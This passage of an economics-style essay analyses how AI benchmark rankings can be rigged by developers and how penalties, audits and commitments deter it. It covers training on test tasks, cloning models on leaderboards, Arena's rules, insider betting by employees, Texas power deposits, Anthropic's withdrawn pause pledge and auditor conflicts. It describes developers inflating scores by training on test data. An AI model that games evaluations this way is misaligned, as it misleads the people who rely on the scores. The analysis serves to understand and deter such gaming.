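Under the arithmetic mean, D's developer can get it ranked first by training it on maths alone, which raises its average to 80. Under the median, the developer has to train D on two tasks, because it needs at least 76 on both. Two tasks are also needed under pairwise majority. All three are needed under mean win rate, because if D comes first in maths and coding but last in law, it wins 6 of its 9 comparisons with rivals, while A wins 7.

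*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* did the same calculation for two real sets of results. For each model, it found the smallest number of tasks the developer would have to train on to promote that model. The table gives the median for each set.

| Ranking rule | Three-task example | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 13 | 16 |
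| Median | 2 | 12 | 23 |
| Pairwise majority | 2 | 12 | 29 |
| Mean win rate | 3 | 22 | 44.5 |

These medians describe a typical model, but a developer whose model is already near the top has the most to gain. On BIG-Bench Hard, 0.98% of models (about 44) could reach first place with five tasks or fewer under the arithmetic mean, compared with 0.49% (about 22) under mean win rate and 0.33% (about 15) under pairwise majority. For serious contenders on that benchmark, pairwise majority was therefore harder to rig than mean win rate.

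The study also proves that finding the cheapest set of tasks to train on is NP-hard under mean win rate, so no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. This offers little practical protection, because the proof concerns the worst cases. The researchers found exact answers for both real benchmarks with standard software, and a developer with enough money could train on every task.

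The numbers are based on the assumption that training on a task always gives a perfect score and never harms performance elsewhere. Real developers might therefore need to train on more tasks to reach first place, or might not reach it. The study covers only direct training on test data, so it doesn't show how well the rules resist other kinds of gaming.

Mean win rate also has a weakness, because it depends on which models take part. Suppose D's developer trains it only on maths and coding, then enters a slightly worse copy of D that scores 99, 99 and 69. D beats the copy on all three tasks, while A beats the copy only in law. D now wins 9 of its 12 comparisons and A wins 8, so D takes first place without any training on law. The copy couldn't have changed the order of A and D under the arithmetic mean or pairwise majority. But pairwise majority can fail to produce a winner if A beats B,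 B beats C and C beats A.

Adding copies of a model can also change rankings based on users' votes. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) added ten copies of whichever model would help a chosen model most. This usually raised the chosen model by one to seven places, but in one case it rose from 19th to 4th. In 2025, HELM replaced mean win rate with average scores, partly because win-rate rankings depended on which other models took part. The change made HELM less vulnerable to copies but probably easier to rig by training on a few tasks.

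### The price of secrecy

Private tasks, random tests and the Ladder all require someone to keep a secret, which makes that person's work harder to check. Outsiders found faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro because they could read them. If the tasks had been private, only their owner could have found the faults, and the owner might not have wanted to announce them. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private benchmarks can reduce public accountability.

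The owner also gains power over developers. In a model by Esposito and Zhang, companies put effort into influencing how much each part of a benchmark counts. They benefit more from this when high scores bring larger rewards and when outsiders can more easily influence the design. The owner can favour a company when it chooses the tasks, without changing any weights after seeing the results. If the tasks are secret, rivals will find it hard to detect this.

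A test may also be hidden from only some developers, as FrontierMath was when OpenAI had access to many of its problems. Secrecy can make such access more valuable, because a company that has seen the problems gains more when its rivals haven't.

A publisher can reveal some of its tasks so that others can check its work. It could publish old tasks when it replaces them, which would let outsiders look for faults and recalculate past scores. It could also release a random sample of current tasks and write new ones to replace them. If outsiders found faults in 8 of 50 tasks drawn from a set of 500, they could estimate that 16% of the set was faulty, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. A sample of that size would be enough to reveal a badly flawed test while keeping the other 450 tasks hidden from developers.

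## Which commitments and penalties make gaming unprofitable?

A publisher that can't make a test hard to game can still make gaming expensive. In the two-effort model, a developer earns R for each point on its score, whether the point comes from real improvement (a) or from gaming (g). Now add an auditor who catches each point of gaming with probability p, and a fine F for every point caught. The developer then maximises

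R(a + g) − c_a·a²/2 − c_g·g²/2 − pFg.

The next point of gaming now brings in R − pF instead of R, so the developer chooses

g = (R − pF)/c_g,

or no gaming at all if pF is at least as large as R. With R = 2, p = 0.25, F = 4 and c_g = 1, the expected fine is 1 per point and gaming halves from 2 points to 1. Real improvement stays at 0.5, so a reader who takes the score at face value overestimates the developer's progress by 1 point instead of 2.

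Doubling either the fine or the chance of detection would end gaming in this example. But if the reward doubles to R = 4 and the fine stays the same, gaming rises to 3 points, which is more than before audits began. A fine set in dollars therefore deters less gaming as the market grows, while a fine set as a share of revenue remains roughly as effective.

Audits can also increase real progress. In the earlier example, when gaming and improvement drew on the same engineers, the developer spent all its effort on gaming. With an expected fine of 1, its two conditions become 4a + g = 2 and a + g = 1, so a = 1/3 and g = 2/3. The score rises by only 1 point instead of 2, but a third of that rise is now real improvement.

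Heavy fines can discourage honest improvement if auditors make mistakes. Suppose auditors mistake 5% of honest improvement for gaming. A fine of 8 with 25% detection ends gaming, but it also reduces improvement from 0.5 to 0.4 points. A fine of 4 with 50% detection also ends gaming, and reduces improvement only to 0.45. Better detection is preferable to a heavier fine here, provided that more thorough auditors don't falsely accuse developers more often.

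### What makes a commitment credible

A penalty deters cheating only if developers and engineers expect someone to impose it. They can foresee that, once the cheating has happened, the publisher or employer may prefer to let it go. A leaderboard that removes a famous model loses visitors, and a company that dismisses a talented engineer for betting gets bad publicity.

A threat or promise is credible when it is public, outsiders can check whether it is kept, and its author would lose something by breaking it. Outsiders don't know what to demand if it is private, and its author can break it unnoticed if they can't check it. An author with nothing to lose by breaking it will keep it only while it is convenient.

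AI companies often meet the first condition without the second. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 reported a score of 73.1% on a test called "Expert-SWE (Internal)", compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. The announcement gave no results for other companies' models and didn't explain how OpenAI had chosen or vetted the tasks.

Ganhotra proposes that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. It would report what reviewers checked and removed, which unstated requirements the tests contain, what the publisher did about leaked answers and how much uncertainty remains. Publishers would also show a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. He wants the same for companies' internal tests.

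An audit trail would make scores much easier to check, but it wouldn't penalise developers for publishing misleading ones. In its GPT-5.5 announcement, OpenAI noted beside the SWE-Bench Pro score that labs had found evidence of memorisation, but published the score anyway. Leaving out an audit trail would cost developers sales if large customers refused to consider scores without one.

### Arena's submission rules

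Arena (formerly LMArena) has had since 2025 to make its rules more credible. Singh and colleagues proposed five changes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out its rules as of late October 2026.

| Proposed change | Arena's rule | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every score permanently, including those of private versions | The developer gets private results and can withdraw a private version. Nobody can stop the test of a public model. | Only for public models |
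| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Developers may test several versions, as far as Arena's system allows | No |
| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | Arena can retire models that are inaccessible, outdated or worse than cheaper ones | No |
| Choose pairs of models so as to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, with adjustments | Partly |
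| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list | Yes |

The missing limit matters because best-of-N selection inflates scores less when N is smaller. In the earlier example, the best of 27 equally good versions scored about 20 points too high, while the best of three would score only about 8.5 points too high. But the limit Singh and colleagues suggest applies to versions tested at the same time, so a developer could still test 27 versions in nine batches of three.

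Singh and colleagues' proposed ban on withdrawing scores would deal with this better, because readers who could see all 27 scores could estimate how much of the winner's lead was luck. But developers might stop testing unfinished models if every bad result became public, and the researchers accept that there are valid reasons for private tests. Arena could address both concerns by keeping the scores private until the developer releases a model from that series, and then publishing them all.

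On another point, Arena did more than it had promised. In its reply to the study, Arena planned to label a score provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the label it introduced in September 2025 covers any model that was tested anonymously before release. However, Arena specifies only that the label stays until there are "enough fresh votes", so outsiders can't check whether it removes the label too early.

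Arena has also changed how often it shows each model. The April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* mentioned showing new and leading models more often. The October version no longer mentions this, though Arena can still adjust the frequencies. Arena says its formula corrects the scores for unequal frequencies, but that wouldn't remove the extra data developers get when their models appear more often.

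The strictest new rule addresses Meta's trick with Llama 4, where the version on the leaderboard wasn't the one people could download. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer and promised to update its own policies (statement reprinted in Willison, 2025). A developer that wants a score before release must now publicly promise to release the model within two weeks, and confirm in writing that the released model is identical to the one Arena tested. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it has tested the released version.

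This commitment is public, and outsiders can compare the two versions once the model is out. But the penalty may come too late. Suppose first place is worth $10 million in publicity, $8 million of it in the first two weeks, and Arena catches half of all switched models when those two weeks end. The expected penalty is half of the remaining $2 million, or $1 million. Refusing early scores for the developer's next few models would deter switching much more, though Arena would also lose the attention those launches bring.

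### Bets by employees

Employers have more power over their staff than a leaderboard has over a developer, but few had used it by early 2026. For *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026), Semafor contacted more than 100 businesses, including banks and law firms, and found that few had explicit rules about prediction markets. OpenAI was an exception, having recently updated its policy to ban bets based on confidential information and then fired an employee who broke the rule.

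Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, told staff in an internal message that the company had fired an employee for insider trading on prediction markets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes Wired. OpenAI hasn't said who the employee was or what the bets were about. Colleagues therefore know that the company enforces its rule, but not what kind of bet it can detect.

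The threat of dismissal may be enough to deter small bets. The four accounts that profited from bets on the GPT-5.2 release date made about $3,250 each. If dismissal would cost an engineer $300,000 in lost earnings, a 1.1% chance of getting caught would cancel out a $3,250 gain. For a gain of $1.2 million, dismissal wouldn't be enough even if detection were certain.

In May 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York accused a Google software engineer of risking about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October and December 2025 and making about $1.2 million in profit (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). He allegedly used an internal tool to look up the year's most popular Google searches, then bet on which celebrities would be among them. The charges carry maximum sentences of 10 to 20 years each. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider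 Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports that he has asked the court to dismiss them.

CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading* reports that Google put the employee on leave and called the alleged bets a serious breach of its policies, but also said that the tool involved was available to all employees. Giving every employee access to information worth a million dollars on a betting site makes such policies harder to enforce. Polymarket says it flagged the trader, which suggests that the site can raise the chance of detection more easily than an employer can, because employers can't see who owns an account there.

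Betting sites can also impose penalties themselves. Kalshi fined a video editor about $20,000, according to *Kalshi cofounder levels off-color remark at MrBeast employee caught for insider trading* (Roberts, 2026). The editor had traded about $4,000 on markets about the YouTube star MrBeast with "near-perfect" success, and later lost the job, as Pollard (2026) reported. If such trades bring in $4,000, a $20,000 fine cancels the expected gain only when the chance of detection is at least 20%. Losing a job as well lowers that threshold considerably.

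Until recently it was unclear whether the law covered such bets. A spokesperson for the internet company GoDaddy said in spring 2026 that existing insider-trading laws didn't cover them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies*. In October, a federal court in New York allowed the first such prosecution to proceed, against a US soldier who allegedly made over $400,000 by betting on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

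The court ruled that US commodities law covers people who trade on misappropriated information, according to Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026). It left open whether these bets are "swaps", a type of financial contract that the law regulates, because that depends on facts that will come out at trial. Two of the five charges apply only to government information, so prosecutors couldn't use them against someone who bet on an AI company's launch date. They could still use the misappropriation charge, but it could be weaker if the bets turn out not to be swaps.

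The wording of a company's ban affects how easily the company can show that someone broke it. OpenAI's rule forbids employees to use confidential information for personal gain, so the company has to show what the employee knew. The storage company Seagate forbids staff any speculative activity about Seagate, so it has to show only that the employee placed the bet. Seagate's broader ban also stops harmless bets by employees who have no confidential information, but they lose little by having to bet on something else. Neither ban stops an employee from passing a confidential date to a friend.

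More companies are adopting rules that restrict employees' participation in prediction markets. AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026) reported Apple's in November. In the spring, an expert interviewed by Bloomberg Government predicted that most companies would wait for a serious enforcement case. There have now been several, but no known criminal case involves an AI model's release date or test score.

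### What forecasters could disclose

Forecasters rarely have an employer who can fire them for trading on their own reports. They could publish a promise not to trade in companies that a forecast affects, starting the day they begin work on it and ending a week after publication. They could also disclose what they already own, and give an outsider their brokerage statements to check that they kept the promise.

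A dated record would have helped settle whether Lotus traded on the Citrini memo. It would have protected an honest co-author as well as exposing a dishonest one. A false statement would also be risky, because prosecutors can compare it with the forecaster's trades, as they did with the short seller Andrew Left.

If a famous forecaster publishes trades immediately, followers may copy them and push up the price, as could happen with Aschenbrenner's fund. It's safer to show the trades to the outsider straight away and to the public a few months later.

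### Deposits for power connections in Texas

With a deposit, unlike a fine, the person who might break a promise pays in advance. Texas has used deposits against duplicate requests for power, which distort forecasts of how much electricity AI will need. Companies planning data centres often request power at several sites before choosing one. A company that wants 200 megawatts and files five requests of that size adds 1,000 megawatts to the queue, though it will use at most 200. Most of these companies probably want a good place in several queues and don't care about the forecast, which they inflate as a side effect.

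Texas's grid operator, ERCOT, already allowed for exaggeration in its 2025 demand forecast. Operating data centres had used only about half of the power they had requested, so ERCOT counted only about half of new requests. Like giving less weight to an inflated test score, this remedy treats accurate claims as if they were exaggerated, so a company that asks for exactly what it needs has only about half of its request counted.

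Under Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, a customer that wants 75 megawatts or more must pay at least $100,000 for a study of the connection. It must also show that it has rights to the site, provide financial security and disclose any similar request in the state that might lead it to change or withdraw this one. Texas has also introduced audits, without which a company could leave its other requests off the form.

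The fee alone would hardly discourage a large company. Suppose an extra request for 200 megawatts has a 10% chance of being the one the company goes ahead with, which would save it $20 million by getting power sooner. The request is then worth $2 million on average, 20 times the minimum fee. If the company also had to put down a deposit of $50,000 per megawatt, or $10 million, and lost it by withdrawing, the 90% chance of withdrawal would cost it $9 million on average, and the request would no longer be worth making. A deposit of about $10,600 per megawatt would be enough to make the request unprofitable.

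A company that is certain to build gets its deposit back and loses only the interest. A deposit is therefore fairer than a high fee, which serious and speculative applicants both pay. But a small company may struggle to find $10 million for a project it intends to build, and a rich one may be willing to lose the deposit.

The length of the queue is a poor measure of whether the Texan rules work, because it also grows when people really want more data centres. A better measure would be the share of requested power that companies eventually use, compared before and after the change. That comparison takes years, since data centres that apply under the new rules still have to be built and filled with computers. A fall in duplicate requests would appear sooner, but only if the audits can find the duplicates that companies don't disclose.

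### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop developing its models if it lacked adequate safeguards. It did so in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how the company handles dangerous capabilities. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

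Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others went on, the least careful developers would set the pace, which might make the world less safe. It also said that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had become dangerous, and that a single company couldn't provide some of the strongest safeguards by itself. The new policy replaces the pledge with published safety plans and risk reports.

Critics replied that a promise to stop is useful only if it holds when stopping would hurt the company. Anthropic had competitors when it first published the policy in 2023, so a close race was exactly when people expected the promise to matter. Outsiders would also find the new condition hard to check, since Anthropic decides for itself whether its lead is significant.

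Some game theory supports Anthropic's first argument. Suppose two developers each decide whether to pause. If both pause, each gets a payoff of 3, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each developer does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both paused than if neither did. A penalty of 2 for carrying on reverses each developer's incentive. If its rival pauses, a developer now gets 2 by carrying on and 3 by pausing. If its rival carries on, it gets −1 by carrying on and 0 by pausing. The penalty has to apply to both developers, and a company can't impose it on its rivals.

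But this argument was available in 2023 too. It's a reason to doubt that Anthropic should ever have made an unconditional pledge, and it doesn't help people who had relied on the pledge. The company could have promised from the start to pause if its main rivals did the same, and that promise would have been easier to keep.

The old pledge was public and partly checkable, although Anthropic judged for itself whether its safeguards were adequate. The company faced little except criticism for breaking it, because it could rewrite the policy. A deposit that Anthropic would lose by carrying on would change its decision only if the deposit were larger than the cost of pausing. Anthropic's yearly revenue, at its third-quarter rate, is more than $50 billion, so if a pause cost it a tenth of that, the deposit would have to be over $5 billion. Its investors would be unlikely to agree to one unless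 rivals had to pay it too.

### Outside audits

Governments can impose the same rule on all large developers, and some are starting to require or encourage outside audits. Illinois will require them from 2028. California's approach includes a registry of auditors, which can help a developer or regulator find one but doesn't by itself make audits stricter.

The federal approach is voluntary. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is public, and outsiders can easily find out whether a company has hired an auditor, but it's much harder to find out whether the auditor looked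 at anything important. A company that ignores the accord breaks no law, so the main penalty is embarrassment, as it was for Anthropic's pledge.

An audit requirement also has to specify what the auditor checks. An auditor who only confirms that a company has a safety policy would pass a company that doesn't follow it. To raise p in the model, the auditor needs to see what outsiders can't, such as training data, the scores of unpublished versions and tests the company ran but left out of its report.

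Esposito and Zhang recommend a similar division for benchmarks, keeping the current questions secret but publishing the procedures for writing, checking and replacing them, under independent governance. An auditor could then examine the questions on the public's behalf. This depends on how good the auditor is, because few other people could reveal that a secret test is faulty.

### Who pays the auditor?

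Credit-rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Until the early 1970s, investors paid for the ratings. The agencies then began to charge the companies that issued the debt, and those companies could hire whichever agency gave them the best grade.

The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its highest rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated that highly that year. The conflict of interest was one cause, but the agencies' models also underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. Many investors who had no such conflict made the same mistake.

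An AI auditor could face the same temptation. Suppose it expects to earn $10 million from a developer over the next five years, and a critical report has a 50% chance of losing it the client. Writing that report would then cost it $5 million on average. A false clean report has a 10% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the auditor $30 million in business from other clients, so the average loss is $3 million. The auditor therefore loses less on average by writing the false report. The temptation is especially strong when there are only a few large developers, because each is a big share of the market.

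If a regulator assigns the auditor and the developer can't replace it, a critical report no longer costs the auditor anything, while a false report still costs it $3 million. The developer can still pay for the audit, as long as the money goes through a common fund and the fee doesn't depend on the result.

There is good evidence from pollution auditing that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports more truthful. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there usually chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of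 their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. Measuring pollution from a chimney is also much simpler than judging whether an AI company's safeguards are adequate, and even an independent auditor could misjudge them. But the effect on the factories suggests that honest audits can improve conduct as well as reports.

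Somebody also has to pay for enough auditing. Esposito and Zhang argue that private benchmark producers spend too little on the quality of their tests because they receive only part of the benefit. Suppose the nth million dollars spent on checking a benchmark is worth 10 − n million dollars to society. Society does best if $9 million is spent, because any further million would be worth less than it costs. A producer that receives only a fifth of the benefit stops at $5 million, and one that receives a tenth or less spends nothing.

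Esposito and Zhang therefore want sustained public or partly public funding. Their evidence on the cost of expert evaluators comes from micro1, a company in that market that may benefit if governments spend more on evaluation, but their argument about underinvestment doesn't depend on those data. Public funding has its own conflict of interest, since a government that wants its country's companies to win the AI race may not want an auditor to slow them down. A levy on all large developers, paid to a body that neither the developers nor ministers can easily defund, would reduce both conflicts.
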